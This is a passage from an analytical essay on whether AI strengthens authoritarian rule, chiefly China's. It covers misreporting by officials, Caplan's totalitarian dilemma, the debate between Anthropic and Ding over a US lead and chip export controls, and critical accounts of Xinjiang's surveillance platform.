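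### What officials hide

Like citizens, local officials and surveillance companies have reasons to mislead the ruler. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local officials know what figures will please their superiors. When the leadership demands stability, officials may leave incidents unreported, and when it demands vigilance, they may exaggerate threats to look busy. Companies that sell surveillance systems have a reason to overstate how well the systems work. An AI system that combines their claims into a precise-looking score can make bad information more convincing.

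Officials can also misuse the controls. In 2022, people in Henan province who could not withdraw their savings from several rural banks planned to travel to protest. Local officials reportedly turned the depositors' Covid health codes red, which stopped them from travelling. The block was quick and easy, but it became a scandal because people could see that it had nothing to do with health. To solve a local problem, the officials also weakened the public trust that the central government needed for the health codes to work.

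Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) make the broadest version of this argument in *Spirals of Delusion*. They think AI may reinforce a regime's own ideology and fantasies, because machine learning tends to repeat the biases in its data and a dictatorship has few critics who are free to point them out. They were answering a popular view, put forward by the historian Yuval Harari, that AI would turn the concentration of information in one place from dictatorship's great weakness into its advantage.

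Suppose, for example, that two towns are equally discontented, but the police wrongly believe the first is worse and send 60% of their officers there. Officers record the trouble they see, so the first town accounts for 60% of recorded trouble. A model that assigns officers according to the records will send 60% to the first town again. Each year's figures will seem to confirm the mistake, and the anger in the second town will stay partly hidden. If the model sends the first town more than its share of recorded trouble, the error will grow.

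Farrell later described the article's arguments as "plausibility claims". The technical part of the spiral is simple to fix. The police could send some officers to randomly chosen places and compare what they found. It is harder to tell a ruler that he has been wrong about the first town. In a democracy a newspaper or an opposition party might do it, but an official who does it in a dictatorship risks his career.

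Much stronger AI could also help with this. Roberts suggests that a government using machines would depend less on human informants whose interests differ from its own. Camera footage and payment records could reach the capital without passing through a county office, and an AI analyst has no promotion to lose by reporting bad news, though the regime may have trained it to avoid unwelcome conclusions. But people still have to install the cameras, turn them on and off, and decide what counts as an incident. As long as people do those jobs, they can falsify what the machines receive, and a more intelligent model at the centre will only partly correct for it.

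### Whether mistakes bring a regime down

Even a badly misinformed regime can survive. During the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, Chinese officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Few failures of information have been worse, yet the Communist Party stayed in power.

In a more recent case, Iran's government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the rules on covering their hair, yet many women went on breaking them. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the cameras did not stop millions of people from joining protests in all 31 provinces in January 2026. The government survived because it still had men, including foreign militias, who would fire live ammunition at protesters. More than 30,000 people may have been killed.

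Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that surveillance works partly by bluff. People who believe the state sees everything censor themselves, and they may lose their fear once they watch it make obvious mistakes. This argument is reasonable for a system that watches much less than it claims to, but it would matter far less if AI could follow everyone closely, because there would be little bluff left to expose.

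Even a strong AI-equipped regime would eventually fall if its chance of making a fatal mistake in any given year stayed above some fixed level, however low. The sceptics only need to show that the chance would stay above such a level. Stronger AI could lower it, mainly by finding organisers sooner and bothering fewer innocent people. AI would help less against a shock that angers everyone at once, or against false reports from officials on whom the ruler still depends.

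## The case that a democratic rival checks the regime

A regime that controlled its own people perfectly could still be vulnerable to pressure from abroad. A democracy with comparable AI might supply that pressure in four ways:

1. It competes with the regime. To keep up, the regime needs talented scientists, who may emigrate if it treats them badly, and officials who report failures honestly.
2. It shows the regime's citizens and officials that people can live differently.
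3. It might defeat the regime in a war, or extract concessions from a regime that fears one.
4. It can refuse to sell the regime advanced technology, such as the chips that train and run AI.

A democratic rival can check a regime through competition and example just by existing and doing reasonably well, but it must be well ahead to do so through defeat or denial. People often conflate these claims, though someone could accept that a rival's existence checks a regime and still doubt that a bigger lead would check it more.

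### Why free countries unsettle totalitarian ones

The classic argument that a democratic rival checks a regime just by existing is Bryan Caplan's "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). Caplan starts by noting that the worst regimes of the twentieth century had little to fear from their own people. Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator, and would probably have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao did rule for life, but neither managed to leave a successor like himself. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping, who took over after a brief power struggle, effectively privatised Chinese farming.

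Caplan thinks new communist leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth mainly because they compared their countries with freer ones. He rejects the explanation that their systems had stopped working, because communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. Totalitarian governments kept most citizens away from foreigners, but senior officials were especially likely to see the outside world for themselves. The people best placed to change the system were therefore among those most likely to lose faith in it.

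A regime could keep its future leaders loyal by cutting the country off from foreign ideas, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But an isolated country grows and learns slowly, and it may fall so far behind that foreign states can remove its government at little risk to themselves. A regime therefore cannot both ensure loyal successors and keep up with its rivals for long. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. It disappears if no free countries are left, either because one totalitarian government rules the world or because a few divide it, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

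In this account, poor performance brings a regime down only by disillusioning the elite or by making the country weak enough to conquer. This weakens the case that competition alone will force a regime to reform, because a leadership that still believes in its system and keeps its nuclear weapons can tolerate a great deal of failure.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one. These estimates show how much weight he gives to having many countries, but they are little evidence of how far a rival weakens one particular regime, because a world government can hardly emerge while the number of countries stays the same.

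His argument also applies less to China than it first seems to. In a footnote, Caplan writes that non-totalitarian authoritarian regimes face only a much weaker version of the dilemma, since many of them offer their citizens reasonable prosperity. He classes post-Mao China as authoritarian. A Chinese official who visits California today sees a richer country, but not one that makes his own look like a failure. If AI helped the Party impose total control and also made China much richer, the comparison would still do less damage than it did to the Soviet elite.

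AI might help a regime avoid the dilemma. Caplan assumes that foreign knowledge comes in through people, who also bring back foreign political ideas. A regime could instead have AI systems read, translate and apply foreign research while most of its scientists and officials stayed at home. Someone would still have to judge the results, and foreign texts carry foreign ideas too. But the regime could expose far fewer people to the outside world and choose them carefully.

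### Anthropic's case for a large lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that came out in May, makes a different argument, in which the size of the democracies' lead is what counts. Like its chief executive, Amodei, Anthropic argues that powerful AI may free authoritarian rulers from their dependence on human enforcers, and it thinks the Chinese Communist Party is the regime most able to use AI in this way. Transformative AI, which it describes as "a country of geniuses in a data center", could in its view exist by 2028. It therefore wants Washington to act now, and sketches two versions of that year:

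| | A commanding American lead | Neck and neck |
|---|---|---|
| What Washington did | Tightened chip controls and disrupted Chinese copying of American models | Left the loopholes open or relaxed the controls |
| American lead over China | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| When China matches the best American models of 2028 | 2029 or 2030 | Within months |
| World market | American, outside a narrow group of autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
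| Political result | Democracies set the rules for AI and gain leverage over Beijing | Authoritarian governments shape the rules, and AI automates repression at scale |

Anthropic also argues that a close race would make companies and governments on both sides less careful about safety.

In the neck-and-neck scenario, which has two AI powers, Anthropic does not expect the mere presence of a powerful democracy to restrain Beijing, so it implicitly disagrees with Caplan. It names four fronts in the competition: model intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution, and resilience, meaning political stability while AI transforms the economy. It considers intelligence the most important and sets resilience aside. But resilience would matter most for Caplan's argument, because a democracy in turmoil gives foreign officials little reason to lose faith in their own system.

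The case for expecting an American lead rests on compute. Anthropic cites an outside analysis of company plans which found that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, will produce 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's share could fall even if its output grows, as long as Nvidia's grows faster. The comparison also leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and any American chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent. Another study that Anthropic cites estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. That is a large advantage, but well short of the 25 to 50 times that the Huawei figures might suggest.

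Anthropic says Chinese models are only months behind because Chinese developers evade the controls. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Anthropic also accuses Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax drew more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

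Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants Washington to restrict, and it would gain customers if the government promoted American AI abroad, which Anthropic also recommends. The Decoder pointed out that the paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls. The paper is advocacy and contains few arguments against its own position, though none of this makes its compute figures wrong.

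### Ding's reply

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, made some of those arguments about two weeks later in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. His main objection is to Anthropic's claim that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and found that they took far longer to spread. Electrification changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. He sees similar obstacles to adopting AI. When three engineers at OpenAI built a software product without writing any code by hand, they spent every Friday for a time cleaning up poor AI output and had to reorganise their jobs around supervising the AI.

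A lead in AI models matters less if adoption is slow, and even a country that matches its rival's best models can be slow to use them. China has strong cloud-computing companies, yet Ding reports that its businesses use the cloud at only half the American rate.

He also writes that it is "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to authoritarianism taking hold elsewhere. He compares the idea to the American hope that the internet would spread democracy, which he thinks overestimated how much a technology can change a political system. He rejects the claim that only two futures are possible. American and Chinese AI are already mixed, he argues, and the American search company Perplexity, for example, offers its subscribers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

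This is a good reply to the claim about other countries, but it leaves open what happens inside China. The regime already represses its people and could become entrenched without exporting anything. Slow adoption of AI across an economy is also weaker evidence that the police will adopt it slowly, because they answer to one government and already collect much of the data. A ministry that wants to search its files with a better model has less reorganising to do than an army or a manufacturing sector.

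Ding warns that export controls may speed up China's development of its own advanced chips and push supply chains into forms that future controls cannot reach. He argues that if AI transforms national power within two years, China has no time to build an independent chip industry, so the controls have little downside. If the transformation takes ten years or more, the controls help less, and China has a decade to escape them. He adds that tighter controls make it harder to cooperate with China on AI safety.

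Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast AI will advance and spread. One reader praised Ding's book but objected that the reply hardly takes seriously the possibility of very fast progress, including AI that helps to build better AI. The criticism is fair. Ding spends one sentence on that possibility, then responds with the three-engineer experiment, which shows what AI needed from people at one moment. Unlike electric motors, which could not reorganise a factory, sufficiently capable AI might do much of the work needed to adopt it. But fast progress would not prove Anthropic right, because although it makes a lead of a given length more valuable, it also brings China to any given level of capability sooner.

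Anthropic also answers the point about self-reliance, noting that Beijing launched its big programmes to build a domestic chip industry years before the controls, and that Chinese executives still describe the chip shortage as their main constraint. One told an interviewer that access to American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect, and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's own chipmakers.

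### Chip sales at the end of 2026

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which was about 18 months behind the company's best products according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). The rule that followed in January requires officials to judge each sale separately and limits shipments to China to half of what Nvidia ships to American customers.

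In July the head of the American export-control bureau told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", AsiaOne reported in *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August Beijing let in a limited number for ByteDance and Tencent. But James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

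Nvidia's sales to China of H200s and related products then grew, reaching $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, but on 17 November the company announced, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, because Beijing wants its companies to use Chinese chips.

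Meanwhile Washington moved against renting chips abroad. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. Exporters of advanced American chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides companies based in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H200 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licences. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials fear that buyers there will divert them.

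The president of Tencent said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. How restrictive the rule proves will depend on how officials use their discretion, and politics could make them stricter or more lenient. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that Trump had suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years. But Democrats, who criticised the H200 sales, won both chambers of Congress in November.

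These events don't settle the dispute about self-reliance. Beijing has held back chips that Washington was willing to sell, so relaxing the controls did not make China content to depend on American suppliers. Ding could argue that the controls had already led Beijing to distrust those suppliers, while Anthropic could argue that Beijing wanted independence all along.

The Chinese government has kept hundreds of thousands of advanced chips waiting in Hong Kong while its own companies are short of computing power. This fits less well with the idea that competition forces a regime to put performance first. The government seems to value independence from foreign suppliers more than catching up with the frontier quickly.

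The November rule will also test Anthropic's explanation of why Chinese models are so close behind. The Indian Express describes a recent study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If smuggled and rented chips keep those developers within months of the frontier, strict enforcement should widen the gap during 2027. If the gap stays the same, Chinese developers are probably making better use of less compute, or copying more, than Anthropic believes.

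### What a lead would do inside China

Even if the policy works and the United States gets the lead that Anthropic wants, China would match the American models of 2028 a year or two later. Epoch AI found that Chinese models already trail by seven months on average, so a lead of 12 to 24 months would delay China by an additional 5 to 17 months.

By a rough calculation, that might change the regime's chance of survival only slightly. The calculation assumes that a certain level of AI would make the Party completely safe, and that until then its risk of falling is the average for single-party regimes in Geddes's data, 8% in five years. The chance that it would fall during the extra months is then between about 0.7% and 2.3%. A growing lead would lengthen the delay. If Chinese developers advanced at half the American pace, they would take eight years to reach a level that American developers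 reached in four, and the chance of a fall during the extra four years would be about 6%.

The average risk may be the wrong one to use, because regimes are more vulnerable at some times than others. Xi Jinping is 73. The delay might matter a great deal if it meant that a disputed succession happened before the Party could automate its police and army. But nobody can time export controls to coincide with a succession.

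Much repression does not need frontier AI. Anthropic's own evidence includes the facial recognition, biometric collection and communications monitoring that China has used in Xinjiang, all with systems far weaker than the best current models. Reading private messages is probably within reach too. A small language model could plausibly read 5,000 words a second on one chip. At that speed, reading 5,000 words a day from each of 1.4 billion people would take about 16,000 chips running continuously. Several large Chinese internet companies have each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. The government could use Chinese open-weight models, which export controls cannot take away.

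Denying a regime chips has a better chance of limiting how much AI it can run. Following everyone's movements on video, or giving every citizen the AI equivalent of a human minder, would take vastly more computing power than reading text. A country short of chips would have to ration this surveillance. But the police would probably get chips before most other users, so a shortage might hurt Chinese companies well before it made citizens any freer.

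A lead could also give the democracy more power to influence the regime from outside. Anthropic expects a lead to bring leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade, but does not list the treatment of Chinese citizens. It also expects the leading AI systems to make it harder for authoritarian states to violate rights, without explaining how they would affect police who use Chinese models.

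A much larger lead might let the United States dictate terms, or even threaten the regime's survival. But the world would then no longer have two AI powers, and Caplan doubted in 2008 that any country could monopolise an AI breakthrough long enough to realign world politics. The short gap between American and Chinese models has so far supported his view. Trying to gain such a lead would also be dangerous while China has nuclear weapons, and it might frighten the Party into tightening its control at home.

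## The case that rivalry strengthens the regime's hold

A powerful rival gives an authoritarian government an enemy to blame, though it may also frighten the rulers. People who think rivalry entrenches such governments argue that rulers can cite the foreign threat to justify measures they would otherwise struggle to defend. The rival does not have to attack or even intend harm, as long as officials and citizens believe that it might.

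### What a foreign enemy does for a ruler

A foreign enemy makes dissent look like treason. In April 2013, five months after Xi Jinping became leader, the Chinese Communist Party's General Office sent officials a secret circular, known as Document No. 9, warning them against seven sets of ideas, including constitutional democracy, civil society and independent journalism. ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013) is a translation of the leaked text. The drafters wrote that "Western anti-China forces" and Chinese dissidents were trying to infiltrate the country's ideology, and their examples included petitions to free political prisoners and demands that officials disclose their assets. By this reasoning, citizens who made such demands were helping a foreign plot.

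In *Party's attempt to crack whip comes under fire*, Boehler reported that Yang Tianshi, a scholar who advised the government, accused the circular's drafters of mistaking legitimate calls for reform for the work of hostile forces. The Party treated the circular as a secret. According to the Washington Examiner's *Forbidden Thoughts*, the journalist Gao Yu confessed on television that by leaking it she had "threatened national interests".

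A foreign enemy also gives the ruler's colleagues a reason to stay united, because it makes losing power worse for them. In Geddes's illustrative numbers, a faction shut out of the leadership gets 3, the leading faction gets 10, and everyone gets 0 if the party falls. Suppose the excluded faction can attempt a coup that will either win it the leadership or bring down the whole party. The coup is worth attempting if its chance of success is above 30%. Now suppose party officials expect a hostile foreign power to back whoever comes next, and fear trials, exile or the break-up of the country, so they value a collapse at −5 instead of 0. The coup is then worth attempting only if its chance of success is above about 53%. Rivalry can also weaken this unity, since a ruler who mishandles a confrontation gives his colleagues a reason to remove him.

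The ruler can use the same enemy to justify purges. Xi's anti-corruption campaign may be an example. In testimony to a congressional commission, *Internal Security & Grand Strategy* (2021), the political scientist Sheena Greitens cited a journalist's report that the campaign was partly a response to the CIA, which had recruited Chinese officials by paying the bribes they needed for promotion. The campaign has particularly targeted the army and the police, whose commanders would be dangerous in a coup.

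Fear of an enemy can also justify larger police budgets. Greitens said in her *Prepared Testimony before the Senate Armed Services Committee* (2021) that China's spending on domestic security had overtaken its military spending, and that much of the increase went to surveillance technology and data systems.

A government that treats AI as a matter of national security can tell AI companies where to buy their chips, as Beijing has done with the H200. It may also get an early look at what they build. Jeffrey Ding concedes in ChinAI that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might oblige a developer to tell the government first about flaws its models discover, though it is unclear whom the rules cover. The Party could probably give such orders without a rival, but a rival makes them easier for engineers and managers to accept.

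Rivalry can give authoritarian governments a reason to help one another. In *China, Regime Security, and Authoritarian Collaboration*, Greitens (2025) argues that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea cooperate on security partly because all four see the United States as a threat to their rulers' hold on power. A Chinese police university trained 19 Iranian police officials in 2017. American prosecutors have alleged that Iran used equipment installed by Huawei to identify and detain protesters in 2009.

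### Orwell's extreme case

The extreme version of the argument appears in a forbidden book within Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Three superstates are permanently at war, but so evenly matched that no two together could conquer the third. Their rulers stopped using atomic bombs once they realised that a few more would end organised society, and their own power with it. They now fight small wars at the edges of their territory and never risk a serious defeat.

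In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the theorist Goldstein argues that the rulers need the war because it uses up goods that would otherwise make people comfortable, educated and hard to govern. It also creates the atmosphere of "a besieged city", in which handing all power to a small group seems necessary for survival. Goldstein thinks the Party's morale matters more than that of the masses, and that hatred of the enemy is strongest among the Party's top members. The war serves these purposes even if it is going badly or not happening at all.

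A bipolar AI world could resemble that of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in one important way, since two nuclear powers that cannot defeat each other could stay hostile for a very long time. But Orwell's superstates have no real ideological differences, and their citizens hardly ever meet a foreigner. A democratic rival would show people under an authoritarian regime that they could be governed differently. Orwell's rulers can also let science decay because their rivals do the same, whereas a government in an AI race has to keep innovating.

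Orwell's theory that rulers must keep people poor also looks weak. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, writes that China's economy grew roughly a hundredfold between the late 1970s and the early 2020s, and the Party is still in power. Orwell's claim about fear still stands because it does not depend on poverty.

### How Chinese doctrine joins foreign and domestic threats

The Party's own doctrine makes it easy to turn a foreign threat into a reason for control at home. In April 2014 Xi presented the "comprehensive national security concept", which covers eleven kinds of security, from military and territorial to cultural, ecological and financial. The most important is political security, which means protecting the Party's leadership, the socialist system and the authority of the central leadership with Xi at its core. Greitens therefore argues that when Chinese officials talk about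 national security, they mean the security of the regime.

Xi also described a more dangerous world than his predecessor had. In November 2012 Hu Jintao said that the balance of international forces was shifting in favour of peace. By spring 2014 Xi was saying that China faced the most complicated internal and external conditions in its history, and that its threats were "interlocked and can be mutually activated". On this view, foreign pressure can set off domestic unrest, and such unrest can invite foreign interference. Greitens infers that a Chinese government in trouble at home might become more active abroad, rather than retreat as American analysts might expect.

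The foreign threat the Party fears is often political rather than military. It uses the term "peaceful evolution" for the idea that Western countries could end communist rule without war by spreading their values until citizens and officials stopped believing in the system. It also fears colour revolutions, popular uprisings such as those in Georgia and Ukraine in the early 2000s, which it regards as Western plots. China and Vietnam named both dangers when they agreed in December 2023 to cooperate on protecting their regimes. Sinopsis' *Safeguarding socialism* traces the fear of cultural subversion back to the start of the Cold War.

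The doctrine stresses prevention because a bad idea can spread before anyone acts on it. Chinese officials compare political threats to viruses and tumours and talk about immunising the population. This gives the police a reason to act against people who have done nothing yet, and it sets no obvious point at which they have done enough.

Xi's reading of the Soviet collapse supports the same conclusion. According to Greitens, he appears to blame a loss of faith in the ideology, corruption, badly managed ethnic relations and weak control over the army and police. All four are failures of the Soviet party, and American military pressure is not among them. A leader who believes this will want tight control at home even if the United States stops competing. But an attractive rival makes a loss of faith more likely, as Caplan argued. Document No. 9 told officials to suppress the comparison that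 Caplan hoped would undermine the regime.

The fear also has some basis. Chinese authorities reportedly broke up a network of American informants shortly before Xi took power, and in July 2023 the CIA's director said publicly that the agency was rebuilding it. Ratner, a former Pentagon official responsible for Asia, complained in *The Fault Lines in China's Power* (2026) that Washington was "not ready to exploit the anxieties that keep China's leaders up at night". Chinese security officials could use that statement to argue for more funding.

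### Whether a bid for the lead provokes a matching one

If threats help the regime, an American attempt to gain a decisive lead in AI could strengthen its hold. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how officials in Washington came to believe that whoever built artificial general intelligence first would seize lasting dominance. Chinese leaders who hear that the United States wants such dominance have a reason to want it too.

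Max Tegmark, who leads an AI research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes this argument in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a response to an earlier essay by Amodei. Amodei had proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would build powerful AI quickly, keep chips from its adversaries and offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it. In his view, even the adversaries would eventually do better to stop competing and accept the offer. Tegmark replies that a Western attempt at this "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one, after which both sides will neglect safety in trying to win.

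Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose if either one finishes. He thinks AI is a suicide race because companies will probably build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. If he is right, neither government gains by racing. But a government that believes it can control its AI will see an ordinary arms race, and his argument will not persuade it to stop.

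Tegmark's argument is mainly about losing control of AI, and if he is right, the race would end the Party's rule along with everyone else's. One reader commented that the real disagreement may be over whether loss of control is a worse danger than permanent authoritarianism. Only the claim about a matching response bears directly on entrenchment, and Tegmark supports it with game theory but no evidence from Chinese decisions. Beijing's chip programmes predate the American controls, which suggests it would have competed anyway, though perhaps with less urgency.

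Tegmark's alternative would not loosen the regime's hold either. He wants both countries to forbid AGI until someone can show that it is safe, while allowing every "tool AI" that people can control and that meets national safety standards. Facial recognition and software that reads private messages would qualify, because people can control them and the Chinese government would write the Chinese standards. The two powers could have a much safer relationship while China kept most of the technology it uses for repression.

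Scholars of international relations call the wider problem a security dilemma, in which one side's efforts to protect itself make the other side feel less safe and respond in kind. Michael Brenes and Van Jackson describe this happening between Washington and Beijing on the Sinica Podcast, and argue that rivalry also weakens democracy. If they are right, a democratic rival would set a worse example. Ordinary reassurance, such as agreeing to limit weapons, would only partly calm a government that also feels threatened by foreign newspapers and charities. Greitens thinks the United States should respect China's legitimate interests but cannot promise the Party that it will stay in power.

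### What came first

If rivalry over AI caused the tightening in China, the tightening should have come after the rivalry began. Most of it came before:

| Date | Tightening in China | Major American measures on trade and technology |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Document No. 9 | None |
| November 2013 to April 2014 | Central National Security Commission and the comprehensive national security concept | None |
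| November 2014 | First Counter-Espionage Law | None |
| 2016–17 | Police build-up and mass repression in Xinjiang | None |
| July 2018 | – | First tariffs of the trade war |
| Summer 2020 | Hong Kong National Security Law | Trade war continues |
| October 2022 | Party Congress report gives national security its own section for the first time | Controls on advanced chips |
| July 2023 | A broader Counter-Espionage Law takes effect | Chip controls continue |

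Xinjiang is the clearest case. The Party recruited large numbers of police there from 2016, and by Greitens's account it turned sharply to repressing Uyghurs as a group in spring 2017, more than a year before the first trade-war tariffs. She and two colleagues concluded that a foreign threat probably contributed, but the threat the Party feared was terrorism brought back to China by Uyghur militants with links to Syria and South-East Asia. Those links were sometimes tenuous, and the response was grossly disproportionate.

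Xi's report at the opening of the Party Congress on 16 October 2022 mentioned security 91 times, according to *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress* (Greitens 2023). The United States had announced its chip controls on 7 October, but they can hardly have been responsible for this emphasis, because the Party spends months drafting these reports. The leadership had approved a new national security strategy in November 2021, and many of the report's themes go back to 2014.

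Rivalry better explains some of what happened after 2018. The Party adopted policies to make the economy more self-sufficient, and the state-security ministry reportedly led a crackdown on foreign companies despite the risk to growth. In May 2023 the National Security Commission discussed the governance of AI and data. But the evidence is mixed. Xi had already told provincial officials in January 2016 that nothing was possible without security and stability, and the release of ChatGPT six months before the commission's meeting might explain its interest in AI as much as the chip controls do.

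Rivalry may also make existing controls harder to remove. Greitens reports signs that some Chinese scholars worry about treating too many things as security threats. They will find it harder to persuade others while the United States is restricting Chinese technology.

### Whether the regime would invoke an enemy anyway

A sceptic can reply that the Party would find a foreign enemy whatever the United States did. Document No. 9 supports this, stating that Western hostility would not change as long as the Party ruled and China kept its form of socialism. The only American policy that could disprove that claim is one the Party would not believe. Repression would then have domestic causes. ThinkTankWeekly's *The Broken China Dream* (2026) summarises a *Foreign Affairs* article that takes this view, attributing Xi's revival of totalitarian institutions to slowing growth and doubts about the Party's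 legitimacy.

The fear may still be sincere. The Diplomat's *Beijing's Peaceful Evolution Paranoia* (2015) argues that it is more than a propaganda tool, and the Party wrote Document No. 9 for its own officials, not for the public. But a sincere fear can be as unresponsive to American behaviour as an invented one, so the test is whether the regime tightens control more when its rival threatens it more.

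If American pressure drives the tightening, new restrictions should follow American measures, fall mainly on people and companies with foreign connections, and become rarer when relations improve. If the regime would invoke an enemy even without that pressure, restrictions should follow domestic trouble such as a slump or a wave of protests, reach people with no foreign connections, and continue when relations improve. New restrictions are a better test than old ones, because agencies and laws tend to outlast the fears that led to them. For example, the Party's national security commissions, which now extend down to county level, would probably survive a long period of good relations.

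On this test, the sequence of events so far supports the sceptical view on surveillance and social control, and gives the rivalry view more support on trade, foreign companies and chips. Control of AI companies is less settled and would be the most informative area to watch. But the coming year will be a poor test, because the Party usually tightens control before a Party Congress and the next one is due in the autumn of 2027. A crackdown in the months after the new American chip rule could be a response to the rule or part of the usual tightening before the congress.

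## How China's surveillance system works and how well it controls dissent

Police surveillance in China relies on the national identity card. People need it to board a train, check into a hotel or register a phone, so many of their activities are recorded under a single number. The police can use those records to stop complaints from becoming protests.

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) describes how local police stop petitioners, people who travel to a provincial capital or to Beijing to complain to higher authorities. Golden Shield, a national project that the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998, gave local police a database of residents and another of people who might threaten stability. When someone in the second database books a ticket to the capital, the software alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. This requires no AI, but it works only on people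 the police have already listed. Newer systems are meant to identify potential threats who aren't yet on the list.

### A case in Xinjiang

The most detailed evidence about one of these newer systems comes from Xinjiang. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that connects officials there to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which pools data on the region's residents. A Berlin security company reverse-engineered the app, and Human Rights Watch published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The investigators had no password and never connected to the central servers, so they learned more about what officials were ordered to do than about how the platform selected suspects.

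In a hypothetical case from Xinjiang in 2018, officials visit a shopkeeper's home and enter her details in the app, including the colour of her car and her height in centimetres. The platform links these to her identity number and adds data on her electricity use and the movements of her phone, card and car. Then her brother moves abroad, and she starts using a phone registered to her cousin.

The platform flags the borrowed phone as a "micro-clue", a departure from its definition of normal behaviour, and the authorities also treat having a relative with foreign links as grounds for an investigation. A local officer receives the task on the app, questions her, checks her phone and files a report. The app lists 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many of the virtual private networks used to get around censorship, and finding one on her phone would add to the suspicion against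 her.

Officials might then leave her alone, confine her to her home town, bar her from public places or send her to a political-education camp. Checkpoints connected to the platform enforce the lighter restrictions. Human Rights Watch compares these restrictions to Mao-era controls, which kept people in the place where they were registered, but says the new system can restrict selected people while other workers travel freely.

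The scale of detention in Xinjiang suggests that such systems did not target terrorists "with precision", despite Chinese officials' claims. Credible estimates put up to a million people in the camps, out of about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in the region. The government said in March 2019 that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Even if all those arrests were justified, the camps may have held about 77 people for each person arrested.

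The authorities may not have seen the other 76 as mistakes. Human Rights Watch concluded that fighting genuine terrorism was not a central goal of the platform, and quoted official documents stating that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". The app also scored officials on how well they did their tasks, which gave them an incentive to follow up alerts without asking whether they made sense.

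The campaign controlled people very effectively, but it also relied on camps, checkpoints and large numbers of new police. Nobody outside the government can tell how much the software added. It probably made sorting people faster, but officers still carried out the detentions.

### Many police forces, many databases

Human Rights Watch thought police elsewhere in China were planning systems of the same basic design, but building them has been slow. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed about 76,000 government procurement notices from 2004 to May 2020 and found local governments buying surveillance equipment everywhere, even in tiny villages. It judged the coordination between these systems "partial at best" and their effectiveness uncertain.

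Surveillance is harder because each police force keeps its own files. NetAskari, a pseudonymous cybersecurity researcher, writes in the newsletter *Smart Policing with Chinese Characters* that Beijing began a major effort in 2017 to get the provincial forces to digitise and merge their data. Nine years later, the data is still split between forces. Rinaldi and Mei (2026) write in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, that Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the bureaucracy that carries it out.

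Rinaldi and Mei examine what Chinese security agencies hope to gain from "intelligentization", the official term for putting AI into their work. They conclude that it gives Beijing a better view of the country without making any office surrender its powers to another, which would be politically much harder. Beijing can instead use a platform that searches every force's files, though county police can still leave a protest out of those files.

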